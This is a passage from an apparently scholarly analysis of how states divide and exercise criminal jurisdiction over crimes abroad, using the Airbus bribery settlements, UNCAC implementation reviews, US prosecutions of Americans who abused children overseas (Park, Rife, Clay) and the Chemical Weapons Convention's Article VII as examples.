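The most detailed criteria are in the *Guidelines for Deciding ‘Which Jurisdiction Should Prosecute?’* (2016) from Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together. The guidelines were first published in 2003 and are not binding. According to Eurojust, the vast majority of member states had set no criteria of their own.

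The guidelines start from a presumption that, if possible, a case should be prosecuted where most of the crime or its most important part occurred, or where most of the loss was suffered. Prosecutors then weigh other factors, including where the suspect, evidence and witnesses are, the victims' interests, and how far each investigation has progressed. The suspect's nationality is only one part of the location factor, alongside residence and personal ties. Within the EU, the suspect's location may be secondary, because one member state can surrender a suspect to another for trial and later take the person back to serve the sentence.

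Eurojust also advises prosecutors not to choose a country simply because its courts can impose longer sentences, because the case would avoid legal obligations that apply elsewhere, or because the proceeds of the crime are more likely to be recovered there. It says costs should count only when all other factors are equally balanced, and prosecutors should not refuse a case because it is not a national priority.

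If A and B were both EU members, these criteria would favour B in the sales manager's case, because the bribe and the contract were both in B and A could surrender the manager. But prosecutors are also supposed to identify the countries where a prosecution has a realistic prospect of success. If B's government were protecting the official, A could argue that B failed this test. The guidelines include no method for resolving that disagreement.

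Eurojust reports that national authorities settle most such conflicts in meetings that it organises. If they do not, its representatives from the countries concerned can issue a joint request asking the authorities to accept that one of them is better placed to investigate or prosecute (Eurojust, 2021), though the authorities can decline.

Some countries' laws require prosecution whenever there is enough evidence, so a prosecutor there may also be unable to give up the case to another state. The framework decision and the guidelines both treat the duty to prosecute as fulfilled when any member state prosecutes the offence. Outside the EU, a prosecutor with such a duty would need to find an exception in national law.

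### The rule against double prosecution

The rule against double prosecution (*ne bis in idem*) may not protect a person tried in one state from a second trial in another. Most countries apply the rule to their own courts. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 also contains it, but the committee that monitors the covenant decided in 1987 that this version covers only repeated trials within one state. The complainant in that case, A.P., had served a Swiss sentence for helping to exchange ransom money from a kidnapping, and an Italian court had then convicted him over the same money.

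Suppression conventions do little to prevent double prosecution. The Budapest Convention's drafters had instructions to consider the problem, but the treaty has no rule on it. The Convention against Corruption has none either. Its Article 41 allows a court to consider an earlier foreign conviction, which could count against the defendant.

National laws differ on whether a foreign judgment bars a second prosecution. In the United States, the constitutional ban on double jeopardy does not stop a different sovereign from prosecuting again, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). Dutch law generally bars a new prosecution after a foreign acquittal, or after a foreign conviction if the person has served the sentence. French law recognises a foreign judgment when France's jurisdiction depends on the nationality of the offender or victim, but not when part of the crime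 took place in France. For example, the oil trader Vitol pleaded guilty in New York in 2007 over kickbacks to Iraq's government, but France prosecuted it as well, and the country's highest court upheld the conviction in 2018.

EU members and the other Schengen countries have gone furthest in preventing repeat prosecutions. Under a 1990 convention, once one of them has finally disposed of a case, the others may not prosecute the same person for the same acts. If the person was sentenced, this protection applies only if the sentence has been served, is being served or can no longer be enforced. The EU's Court of Justice has read the rule broadly. In 2003 it held that a settlement with a prosecutor can count as a final disposal, even if no judge took part. In 2006 it held that importing drugs into Norway and exporting the same drugs from Belgium could be the same acts, although the two countries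 charged different offences.

This rule protects defendants well, but it is a poor way to choose between states because it favours whichever finishes first. A quick, lenient settlement in one member state can block a stronger case in another. Prosecutors therefore have a good reason to consult each other early, and a suspect has a reason to settle with the most lenient one.

### The Airbus settlements

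Prosecutors from France, the United Kingdom and the United States had to divide a very large investigation of the aircraft maker Airbus. Over several years, the company had used intermediaries to bribe officials and airline executives in many countries to buy its aircraft. In *Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Airbus SE*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2020) approved the British settlement and explained how it fitted with the French and American ones.

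The case began in 2015, when a British government agency that supports exports questioned what Airbus had told it about an agent in Sri Lanka. Airbus reported its concerns to Britain's Serious Fraud Office in April 2016, and British and French prosecutors both opened investigations that July. In January 2017 they formed a joint investigation team under EU law. The team covered more than 1,750 intermediaries and concentrated on about 110 that had raised suspicions. American authorities ran a parallel investigation. All three countries completed their settlements on 31 January 2020, the United Kingdom's last day in the EU.

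| State | Link to the case | Conduct covered | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Airbus's operational base | Bribery in China, Colombia, Nepal, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates | €2,083 million |
| United Kingdom | Airbus carried on part of its business there | Failure to prevent bribery in Ghana, Indonesia, Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Taiwan | €984 million, plus €7 million in costs |
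| United States | Emails sent from the country and trips provided there; applications for arms-export licences | Bribery in China; failure to disclose payments to agents in arms sales | €526 million |

The total, without the British costs, was €3.59 billion. France received 58% of it, the United Kingdom 27% and the United States 15%.

France had the most obvious claim. The department that appointed the intermediaries for commercial aircraft sales belonged to a French subsidiary, so much of the wrongdoing probably took place in France.

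The British claim depended on section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, under which even a foreign company can be liable for failing to prevent bribery anywhere in the world if it carries on any part of its business in the United Kingdom. Airbus managed two British subsidiaries and accepted that the law applied to it. Sharp called this an unprecedented step for a French and Dutch company whose conduct had been almost entirely overseas. Because Airbus did not contest the point, the court did not have to decide how far the statute reaches.

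The American claim to jurisdiction over the bribery was weaker. Airbus had no US-listed securities that would have brought it under the main American bribery provisions. According to the law firm Goodwin, jurisdiction came from emails that Airbus staff and agents sent while in the country and from luxury trips there for Chinese officials. Cleary Gottlieb's *Airbus Enters into a Coordinated Resolution of Foreign Bribery Investigation* (2020) reports that the American agreement included a concession that this territorial jurisdiction was limited and that France and the United Kingdom had stronger grounds to punish the bribery. The United States had a much stronger claim over the arms-export offences, because Airbus had given incomplete information to the State Department.

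The prosecutors divided the work mainly by country and customer, with some overlap. British investigators led the work on Colombia, but the French settlement included it "to reflect French primacy" in the joint investigation. Both the French and the American settlements covered bribery in China. No rule against double prosecution prevented this overlap, so the two governments dealt with it by adjusting the fine. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the American fine fell from about $2.3 billion to $527 million because of what Airbus was paying France. Of the $527 million, $294.5 million was for bribery. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Airbus Agrees to Pay over $3.9 Billion in Global Penalties* (2020) confirms that the department credited part of the French payment.

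The British penalty also took account of the French and American ones. Under English sentencing guidelines, courts normally start with the gross profit from the corrupt contracts and multiply it according to the company's culpability. For the four counts involving airlines, the profit was about €954 million, and tripling it would have given almost €2.9 billion. The parties instead averaged the profit across the four counts, which gave €239 million, and tripled that. They added €80 million for Ghana and halved the result to reward Airbus for settling and cooperating, which left €398 million. Airbus also gave up €586 million in profits. Sharp accepted the averaging as proportionate, partly because the company was paying €2.6 billion to France and the United States. For one contract in Ghana, British prosecutors did not claim the profits at all, because the Americans intended to impose an equivalent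 fine.

The three states also coordinated their later supervision of the company. France's anti-corruption agency was to monitor it for three years, so neither the United Kingdom nor the United States appointed a monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice later asked the court to dismiss its charges against the company permanently.

France's position was also strong because of its control over the evidence. A French law restricts the disclosure of information for use in foreign proceedings, and French authorities decided which documents reached the British investigators. They also judged that publishing the values of particular contracts would harm France's essential interests. Such control gives a state an advantage in any negotiation, whatever the strength of its legal claim.

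### Bargaining or a fixed order

The Airbus case went well by the standards of the consultation clauses, because the prosecutors avoided three competing trials and adjusted their penalties to account for each other's. Airbus benefited too. An opinion piece from Euronews (2020) argues that a coordinated settlement lets a company resolve its misconduct cases in every country at once, and notes that Airbus's share price rose on the day of the announcement.

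Critics object that such bargains are opaque. As the statute requires, Sharp heard the British application in private before giving final approval in public. Her judgment gives detailed reasons for the British terms but explains Colombia's move from one file to the other in only a few words about "French primacy". The problem is worse for individual suspects. ECBA's *Which is the best jurisdiction for your client to be prosecuted in?* says that the choice of country typically reflects only the prosecution's perspective, although it can determine the sentence a defendant faces and the language of the trial.

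Informal bargaining also favours states with large markets and well-funded prosecutors. The United States, though the most powerful state involved, conceded that its claim was weaker and took the smallest share. But the states where the bribes were paid or received, such as Ghana, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, were not parties to the settlements and received none of the money. British prosecutors sought no compensation for victims. They reasoned that they could not easily quantify a loss, that they had no evidence the aircraft were defective or unwanted, and that victims could still bring claims. Those reasons are respectable under English law, but they leave poorer states to start their own cases after the richer ones have settled.

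A fixed ranking would be more transparent, and states can agree on one. The 1951 agreement on NATO forces stationed abroad gives the soldiers' own state the first right to prosecute certain offences, such as those committed on duty, and gives the host state the first right over most others. This arrangement works between allies who have a continuing relationship and can predict the kinds of cases that will arise.

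Ranking the states' claims would have worked badly in the Airbus case. Putting the company's state of registration first would have given the case to the Netherlands, which took no part in the settlements. Putting the place of the bribe first would have split the case among a dozen countries. In Ghana, where the intermediary was a close relative of a high-ranking elected official, prosecutors might still have acted, but other states would have had to wait to find out. Sharp withheld the names of individuals partly because some were in countries with human rights concerns where corruption can carry the death penalty. A strict territorial ranking could have sent their cases to those countries' courts.

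Negotiators could add an exception for states that are unwilling or unable to prosecute. Under a similar exception in the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court must leave a case to a state that is dealing with it unless that state is unwilling or genuinely unable to do so. But the court's judges decide whether that exception applies. If two governments had no court to decide between them, each could declare the other unwilling, and they would again have to negotiate over who prosecutes.

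The objection about opacity is therefore a better argument for improving procedure than for ranking the claims. A treaty could oblige a party to notify the other states concerned when it opens a case, to answer a request for consultation by a set date, and to give written reasons for the outcome. EU law already contains versions of the first two duties, and negotiators of any new treaty, including one on AI, could adopt all three without settling which state has the best claim. Notification would help the weaker states most, because Sri Lanka or Ghana could then ask for evidence or a share of the penalty before the other governments had divided the case.

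## Putting the clauses into national law and using them

A state can bring a case only if its own laws allow it, and ratifying a treaty does not always change those laws. In dualist countries, a treaty has no effect in the courts until the legislature passes a statute to implement it. In monist countries, a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of national law, but courts can apply a provision directly only if it is detailed enough to work without a statute. Jurisdiction clauses seldom are, because they require the state to "take such measures as may be necessary" to establish jurisdiction instead of establishing it directly. The first case against Hissène Habré in Senegal failed because Senegal had not passed a statute giving its courts jurisdiction.

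### What the UN review found on Article 42

The parties to the Convention against Corruption review each other's laws, and these reviews give an unusually broad picture of how far states have enacted a jurisdiction clause. UNODC's *State of implementation of the United Nations Convention against Corruption* (2017) draws together the reviews of 156 parties from a cycle that began in 2010.

| Jurisdiction under Article 42 | Status | What the reviews found |
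|---|---|---|
| Acts on the state's territory | Required | Nearly all parties have it; one seems to have no rules on jurisdiction at all |
| Acts on its ships and aircraft | Required | About one party in six, mostly common-law states, lacks it or has it only in part |
| Nationals it refuses to extradite because they are nationals | Required | Most parties have it, at least to some extent |
| Acts by its nationals abroad | Optional | Most parties have it, at least for foreign bribery or money-laundering; reviewers noted problems in about a fifth |
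| Acts abroad by stateless residents | Optional | At least a quarter of parties do not cover them |
| Acts abroad against its nationals | Optional | About half lack it, restrict it or define it unclearly |
| Other suspects it does not extradite | Optional | Most parties lack it or have it only in limited circumstances |

UNODC gives no exact number of states with nationality jurisdiction. A fifth of 156 is about 31, so up to 125 parties may have had this jurisdiction without that kind of problem. But "most" includes states that cover foreign bribery or money-laundering and leave out other corruption offences, such as embezzlement.

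Where reviewers noted problems, the law often covered only a few people, such as diplomats and other officials serving abroad. Such a law would not cover the sales manager who pays a road official in state B. Several other states require dual criminality. That requirement matters less for bribery than for hacking tools, because the convention requires every party to punish the bribery of its own officials, and B's law will normally do so. UNODC adds that the two states need not classify the offence in the same way, and that an expired time limit for prosecution in B makes no difference.

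A more serious obstacle in some states is that prosecutors can act only if the victim complains or the authorities of the country where the offence took place officially report it. Bribery seldom has an individual victim who knows about it, and the authorities who would have to report it belong to the government whose official took the money. Other states can prosecute a national for an act abroad only if it harmed another of their nationals, or only after they have refused extradition.

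Reviewers recommended that several states drop such conditions, although UNODC acknowledges that the clause on nationals is optional. UNODC also argues that Article 16(1) makes nationality jurisdiction necessary, because it requires parties to make bribing foreign officials a crime and nationals usually commit this offence abroad. This argument is hard to reconcile with the word "may" in Article 42(2). A state can comply with both articles as written by making foreign bribery a crime and punishing it whenever part of the deal takes place on its territory. UNODC's point is stronger as practical advice, since a foreign bribery law that doesn't cover conduct abroad misses many of the bribes it is meant to punish.

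Some states had not made foreign bribery a crime, so their prosecutors could not charge it even under a general rule covering nationals' crimes abroad.

According to UNODC, the reviews led many countries to change their anti-corruption laws. UNODC is the secretariat of the review process, so it has some interest in reporting that the process works. It also does not say how many of the changes concerned jurisdiction. Still, the reviews produced specific recommendations on a clause that most states could otherwise have ignored without breaching any obligation.

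### The American foreign bribery law after 1998

The United States has banned bribing foreign officials since 1977, under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. At first the Act applied to American citizens and companies only if they used the mail or another "instrumentality of interstate commerce" to further the bribe. The term is broad. Politicsweb's *How the US outlaws bribery in foreign lands* lists telephone calls, faxes, wire transfers and international travel as examples. But if the sales manager had been an American already living in B who arranged the deal there in person and paid in local cash, prosecutors would have had nothing to connect the bribe to interstate commerce.

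The United States signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997. The convention also called for nationality jurisdiction, but according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary, only where this was consistent with a party's legal and constitutional principles. The U.S. government could therefore have argued, like state C in the earlier example, that its principles did not require it to cover bribery.

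The International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act of 1998 made it unlawful for any "United States person" to do anything abroad to further a bribe to a foreign official, whether or not the person uses the mail or interstate commerce. In his *Statement on Signing the International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act of 1998* (1998), President Clinton said that the Act implemented the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention and allowed the United States to proceed with ratification.

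The Act's title suggests one reason Congress did not use the available excuse. American companies had been subject to a foreign bribery law for two decades while most of their competitors had not, and the convention was likely to bring those competitors under similar laws.

A "United States person" is an American national or a business organised under American law. By naming companies, Congress avoided the uncertainty in the Budapest Convention over whether a home state must be able to punish a company for what its staff do abroad. But the new rule does not cover all of a company's staff. If the sales director is a citizen of C and pays the bribe entirely within B, the company may be liable for the director's act, but the director is not a United States person. To charge the director, prosecutors would need one of the older links, such as a payment sent through an American bank.

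### One offence in four versions

Congress took much longer to cover Americans who sexually abuse children abroad. In *Prosecuting Sexual Exploitation*, Beale (2020) traces the original offence to an amendment by Senator Charles Grassley, who wanted to combat child prostitution in the sex tourism industry. Congress then changed the offence three times.

| Year | What the law covered | What it left out |
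|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Travelling with the intent to have sex with a minor | People whose intent at the time of travel prosecutors could not prove |
| 2003 | Travelling abroad and then abusing a child, whatever the purpose of the trip | Possibly, Americans who had settled abroad |
| 2013 | Also, abuse by citizens and permanent residents who live abroad, even temporarily | Producing abuse images |
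| 2015 | Also, producing abuse images | |

In 2002, the United States ratified an optional protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The protocol requires its parties to criminalise acts including offering or obtaining a child for prostitution and producing child abuse images. Its clause on jurisdiction over nationals' conduct abroad is optional, and the United States at first chose not to use it. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, criticised the resulting gaps in American law in 2008 and 2013. American law took about thirteen years from ratification to reach its present coverage, even though the government supported the treaty's aims throughout.

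### Park and Rife

Several defendants have argued that Congress had no power to pass this law. The American constitution lists Congress's powers, and the list includes no general power to punish crimes abroad. The government has relied on the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and the power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's functions, including treaties. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about a treaty protecting migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that a statute carrying out a valid treaty is also valid, even if Congress could not have passed it without the treaty.

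Joseph Ricky Park, an American with a 1987 conviction for child sexual abuse, was teaching English in Hanoi in 2015. The government alleged that he abused an eleven-year-old boy there and produced abuse images. A trial judge dismissed the charge in 2018, finding that neither Congress's power over foreign commerce nor its power to implement treaties supported it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reinstated the charge in *United States of America v. Joseph Ricky Park* (2019).

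The court asked whether the statute was "rationally related" to carrying out the protocol, which is a lenient test. The images were the easier part because the protocol requires parties to make producing them a crime and allows parties to prosecute their nationals for doing so anywhere. Park objected that the protocol covers only commercial production, but the court found no such limit in the text.

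Abuse without payment was a harder case because the protocol does not directly address it. But the protocol sets only a minimum, and the D.C. Circuit gave three reasons why Congress could go further and punish unpaid abuse as a means of fighting the commercial trade. First, if unpaid abuse abroad were legal for Americans, some would travel for it. Second, stricter supervision of sex offenders at home had led some to move abroad, so the United States was in effect passing a danger to its treaty partners. Third, payment is often hard to prove, since an abuser may offer a child meals, gifts or, as Park allegedly did, English lessons.

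The court also upheld the charge under the foreign commerce power, reasoning that private abuse and homemade images, taken together, affect the international market in both. One of the three judges, Thomas Griffith, agreed about the treaty and thought the court should have stopped there.

Micky Rife moved from Kentucky to Cambodia in 2012 and taught in an elementary school. He later admitted abusing two of his pupils, pleaded guilty and received 21 years in prison, but kept the right to challenge the statute. In *United States v. Micky Rife* (2022), the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Kentucky and three other states, upheld the conviction with obvious reluctance.

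The majority rejected the foreign commerce argument outright. It took "commerce" to mean what people understood by it when the constitution was adopted, which was trade and the transport that goes with it. Rife had not paid for anything, and his journey had ended years before the abuse. If travelling abroad once were enough, the judges wrote, Congress could regulate anything an American did there afterwards, "from marrying a foreign national to consuming foie gras".

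They were nearly as doubtful about the treaty power. If any valid treaty can expand Congress's powers, the president and two-thirds of the Senate can give Congress powers that the constitution withheld, and a treaty on climate change or infectious disease might let it regulate almost anything. The majority found it implausible that the founders intended this, but *Missouri v. Holland* bound the court, and the judges upheld the conviction "based on *Holland* alone". Judge Jane Stranch agreed with the result but criticised her colleagues for ruling on foreign commerce when they had no need to.

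The Sixth Circuit distinguished *Park* on its facts, because Park's charge included abuse images and he had used lessons to reach the child. These facts explain only part of the difference. The Washington court applied modern case law, under which Congress may regulate activities that substantially affect trade, but the Sixth Circuit refused to extend that case law to foreign commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Foreign Commerce Clause Power Questioned* (2022) notes that the Sixth Circuit's decision conflicts with other appeals courts' decisions and that its language invites the Supreme Court to reconsider.

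In *U.S. v. Clay* (2025), the Third Circuit upheld the same statute under both powers. Corrigan Clay had abused his adopted daughter while living in Haiti, and no payment was involved, so the facts were close to Rife's. Unlike Rife, Clay travelled back to the United States several times a year, which the court counted as a continuing link with foreign commerce. In *Corrigan Clay, Petitioner v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 17 November 2025. Such a refusal sets no precedent, so the disagreement between the appeals courts remains.

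Courts have so far upheld the statute everywhere they have tested it. If the Supreme Court overruled *Missouri v. Holland*, someone like Rife could no longer be convicted in Kentucky under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, but someone like Clay could still be convicted in Pennsylvania. The foreign bribery law is probably safer, because a bribe to win business is closely tied to trade even under a narrow definition of commerce.

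These cases also show that ratifying a treaty with an optional clause can matter in a federal state whose legislature has limited powers, even if the treaty demands very little. Customary international law already allowed the United States to punish its citizens for crimes abroad, but a treaty containing such a clause gave Congress the power under domestic law to legislate. In the Sixth Circuit, such a treaty is the only source of that power. The D.C. Circuit relied on the optional clause as evidence that the parties expected each other to pursue their nationals abroad.

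### How often prosecutors use these laws

UNODC's chapter on jurisdiction counts the laws states have passed rather than the cases they have brought, so a state that has never charged a national for bribery abroad can appear in it as fully compliant.

The American judgments give a rough idea of how one country has used its law on child abuse. Between 2007 and 2025, appeals courts ruled on the offence in at least nine cases, involving abuse in countries such as Cambodia, Vietnam and Haiti. The true number of prosecutions must be higher, because defendants who plead guilty often do not appeal. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit said that Park's prosecution was one of the first under the wording Congress added in 2013 for Americans living abroad. It also cited estimates that Americans make up about a quarter of the world's sex tourists. Those estimates are uncertain, but the number of known cases looks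 small in comparison.

Child abuse by travellers ought to be a favourable test for nationality jurisdiction, because almost every government condemns the crime, the penalties are heavy, and host states often welcome help. The congressional committee that considered the 2003 law reported that countries with weak police forces or corrupt officials were asking the United States to act, and that some blamed the United States for the problem. A 2012 UN report cited by the D.C. Circuit found that when one country tightens its enforcement, offenders move to neighbouring countries. Their home state's law still applies to them there, but somebody has to find them and prove the case.

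### Finding the suspect

Park's history, as the government presented it, shows how long this can take. After his first prison sentence he went to Mexico, which extradited him in 1995. Cuba later imprisoned him for almost three years. In 2009 South Korea revoked his visa, in 2013 Saudi Arabia told him to leave, and in 2015 Vietnam deported him to Thailand. American agents arrested him in January 2016, when he flew to Guam, an American territory.

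Expelling a suspect is much cheaper for a host state than a trial and removes the danger to local children, but it moves that danger to the next country. A presence-based duty to extradite or prosecute would normally rule this out. A more modest rule could require the host state to tell a person's home state before expelling them, and to hold them briefly if the home state asks for extradition. Either rule would help only if the host state already has enough information to suspect a crime.

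Rife was easier to find. Cambodian authorities opened an investigation in 2018 and informed his school, which dismissed him. Four days later he flew home to Kentucky, where federal agents interviewed him and he confessed.

### Evidence and witnesses abroad

Rife and Clay both pleaded guilty, so prosecutors did not have to prove the abuse at a trial. Without Rife's confession, the case would have depended heavily on two girls in Cambodia, one of whom was four or five when he abused her and the other seven or eight. American defendants generally have the right to confront the witnesses against them, but a court in Kentucky cannot compel a Cambodian family to come and testify. It has more power over Americans abroad. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld penalties against an American living in France who had ignored orders to come home and testify, reasoning that citizenship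 carries duties that continue abroad.

Park's prosecution depended on luck as well as cooperation. The boy's mother reported him to the American State Department. After his deportation, Park asked a friend in Hanoi to collect his belongings, and the friend found abuse images on his computer and gave them to American agents. Vietnam appears to have helped with his arrest and did not object to the prosecution. The D.C. Circuit noted that Vietnam had also ratified the protocol, so it could hardly complain that the United States was interfering in its affairs. A shared treaty can remove that diplomatic obstacle to prosecution even if it doesn't help prosecutors obtain evidence.

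Prosecutors normally have to ask the host state for legal assistance to obtain evidence that nobody volunteers. Its authorities check the request against their own law and may need a court order before they can question a witness or seize documents. Treaties can make this easier by requiring states to name an office that handles requests, limiting the grounds for refusal and allowing witnesses to testify by video. In its reviews of the corruption convention, UNODC found that many states were relaxing their requirements and that a substantial number accept requests in foreign languages.

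The biggest remaining problems with international cooperation appeared to be operational. Some countries lacked the equipment or trained staff for video hearings. A treaty can allow video testimony, but it can supply the staff only if richer parties agree to pay for them. The court in the home state must also be willing to accept such testimony.

A rule can exist on paper and still fail, as with access to bank records. The Convention against Corruption requires parties to be able to overcome bank secrecy in their own investigations, but UNODC found serious limits in about twelve states. In at least nine of them, investigators seemed able to lift bank secrecy only in domestic money-laundering cases, not for other corruption offences. Elsewhere, the procedure caused delays. One country required written permission from the head of the central bank. In another, a court order went first to the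 banking associations, which passed it on to several hundred banks, and both the associations and the banks could challenge it. If local police have to wait weeks for the records of the account that received the sales manager's cash, foreign prosecutors will probably wait longer.

A treaty could set deadlines for replies. The Convention against Corruption requires only that a state carry out a request "as soon as possible" and take account of any deadline the requesting state suggests. Fixed deadlines would expose slow states, but they would do little about a government protecting the official who took the bribe, because it could reply on time that it had found nothing. Cambodia and Vietnam had no such reason to obstruct the cases against Rife and Park, which may be one reason those cases reached an American court.

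Distance can also make a trial unfair to the defendant. A teacher accused of abuse in Phnom Penh might need colleagues, school records or a medical expert from there to answer the charge. Legal assistance treaties generally provide for requests between governments, so the defence depends on a court or the prosecutors to ask on its behalf. Negotiators could require states to treat requests made for the defence like those made for the prosecution. The host state's police may also have asked a child leading questions or put pressure on a suspect. A treaty can set standards for how police record interviews, but the home court will still have to exclude unreliable evidence, even if this ends the case.

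### Prosecutors' priorities

A prosecutor who has the suspect and could get the evidence may still decide to spend the money elsewhere. A case about events abroad needs interpreters, travel and months of correspondence, and the prosecutor's office does not answer to the victims. In corruption cases the home state may even benefit from the crime, since its company won the contract. UNODC found that immunities and prosecutors' improper use of their discretion were obstructing investigations in some countries.

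The treaties are designed to let national authorities decide whether to bring charges, even under the duty to extradite or prosecute. A stricter duty would force prosecutors to pursue weak cases and threaten their independence, which protects defendants from political trials.

Public pressure is therefore the main tool left, and it works better on statutes than on decisions about individual cases. Outsiders can read a law and see that it omits Americans living abroad, as the UN committee did, but they cannot easily find out that an office in Kentucky or Paris received a report and took no action. UNODC's reviewers often recommended that states set up systems for collecting data. A treaty could go further and, while leaving governments free not to act, require each party to publish how many reports it received about its nationals' conduct abroad, how many investigations it opened and how each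 one ended.

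## The Chemical Weapons Convention and other arms-control treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each party to apply its penal law to nationals who make or use chemical weapons abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons publishes a yearly table of the parties that report having done so, so the public record for this clause is clearer than for most such clauses.

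### A ban on states that also covers people

The Chemical Weapons Convention begins with the obligations of states, whereas the conventions on torture, bribery and hacking deal with crimes that people commit. In Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article VII then requires each party to forbid people and companies from engaging in the same activities.

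A treaty on a dangerous technology benefits from both restricting states and obliging them to punish individuals, because governments and private groups may each want the technology. If a treaty only obliged states to punish individuals, a government could run a weapons programme and exempt its own staff from the law. If it restricted only states, someone could make nerve agent in a country with no law against it, possibly without any state breaking the treaty. Some draft AI treaties borrow this structure.

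Syria shows why a criminal statute alone would not be enough. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, has issued four reports identifying the Syrian armed forces as users of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). A Syrian law against chemical weapons would have done little because the government responsible for enforcing it was the offender. Since the convention also bans states from using these weapons, the other parties had grounds for a complaint against Syria itself.

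The convention's prohibitions bind states, so legislators must reword them to create crimes. The convention defines chemical weapons largely by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and held in types and quantities consistent with that use. Chlorine, for example, can purify water or fill a bomb, so a prosecutor has to prove which use the defendant intended. A 1996 model law, reproduced in the OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), adds the verbs "own" and "possess" to those in Article I in order to provide effective penalties for people who prepare terrorist attacks.

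### The three parts of Article VII(1)

Suppose a chemist from state A, employed by a company organised in A, makes nerve agent in a rented laboratory in state D.

Subparagraph (a) mainly concerns D, which must prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory, and in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids states to do. D's ban therefore has to cover both the chemist and the company. D must also enact penal legislation. According to the OPCW, this legislation may carry criminal or administrative sanctions, and some states punish minor breaches administratively.

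Under subparagraph (b), D may not permit the activity in any place under its control, even one that is not legally its own, such as territory its army occupies. The subparagraph does not mention penal law, so D could presumably comply by closing the laboratory. The OPCW nevertheless derived a duty of enforcement from it in 1998, and thought that this would "certainly mean criminal prosecution" where someone had broken the criminal law. But that argument applies only to places a state controls, so A has no duty under subparagraph (b) to prosecute the chemist for what happened in D.

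Subparagraph (c), the clause on nationals, requires A to extend the penal legislation it enacted under (a) to prohibited activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality, in conformity with international law". A therefore needs a law that covers the chemist's work in D, even if D is North Korea, which has never joined the convention.

The convention does not explain the words "in conformity with international law". They are probably a reminder that a state may not send its police into another country, and that some people have immunity. OPCW staff, for example, cannot be tried for a breach until the organisation waives their immunity. The words can hardly mean that a state needs permission from the country where its nationals acted before it can legislate, since customary law already lets states punish their nationals for acts abroad.

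### What the clause on nationals leaves out

Subparagraph (c) has no dual criminality condition, so A's duty does not depend on whether D punishes the same act. In this respect it is as strict as the torture convention and stricter than the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime.

Dual criminality can still be an obstacle when State A asks State D for evidence, as the OPCW pointed out in 1998. If State D has never passed a law against chemical weapons, State A may have jurisdiction over the chemist but no access to the laboratory's records. Each party that fails to legislate therefore makes the other parties' laws harder to enforce.

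The duty to cover conduct abroad also leaves out companies, because subparagraph (c) applies only to natural persons, whereas (a) applies to legal persons too. If the company sends a chemist to D who is a national of C rather than A, the convention does not require A to apply its law to either the chemist or the company. The Chemical Weapons Convention is clear about companies abroad, while the Budapest Convention leaves their position uncertain.

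States may go further than the Convention requires, and some have. The United Kingdom's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies to acts abroad by companies incorporated in the country as well as by its nationals. India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000 applies to citizens outside India and to the foreign "associates, branches or subsidiaries" of Indian companies. The Indian rule is more ambitious because a foreign subsidiary is often organised under the law of the country where it operates, and that country may regard it as a local company that India has no right to regulate.

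The convention also lacks a duty to extradite or prosecute. Suppose the chemist's customer, a citizen of C, moves to A. Nothing in Article VII expressly obliges A to arrest the customer, extradite them or submit the case to its prosecutors. Article VII(2) requires the parties only to cooperate and to provide "the appropriate form of legal assistance", without listing the forms that assistance can take.

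In a 1998 note, the OPCW tried to read more into the convention. It argued that any party, or the organisation itself, may ask another party to prosecute, and that the other party must respond. It added that a state refusing extradition "will be expected" to bring the suspect before its own courts. It based this last claim on a scholarly book about the duty to extradite or prosecute rather than on the convention, whose text would support a party that disagreed.

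The Terrorist Bombings Convention fills part of the gap. Its definition of a lethal device includes toxic chemicals, so people who release nerve gas in a public place to kill can come under its clauses on nationals and on extradition or prosecution. Someone who only makes or stores the agent may not. In 1998 the OPCW suggested a protocol that would specify the forms of legal assistance and limit the grounds for refusing it. For instance, mutual assistance treaties usually let states refuse help with military offences, which makes little sense for chemical weapons. The parties have not adopted such a protocol.

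The convention also does not direct states with concurrent jurisdiction to consult each other. By 1998 states had examined only one scenario of concurrent jurisdiction, in which an OPCW inspector leaks confidential information. Experts considered whether the Netherlands, which hosts the organisation, should share jurisdiction over such leaks, but reached no conclusion.

A state can close many of these gaps for itself by adopting universal jurisdiction, which the convention neither requires nor forbids. OPCW (2014) names Sweden, Belgium, Finland, Indonesia, Liberia and Switzerland as states that have done this. Under Sweden's law, a Swedish court can try the customer whatever their nationality and wherever the crime took place.

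### "Jurisdiction or control" in other treaties

Other arms-control treaties also make states pass a ban on to people, but most of them are vaguer about nationals abroad.

| Treaty | Year | Article | What the state must do | Where or to whom the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | IV | "prohibit and prevent" | In its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" |
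| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | VII(1)(c) | Extend its penal legislation | Natural persons of its nationality, anywhere |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | III(1)(c) | "prohibit" | Natural persons of its nationality, anywhere |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | 9 | "prevent and suppress", including by penal sanctions | "persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control" |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | 5(2) | The same | The same |

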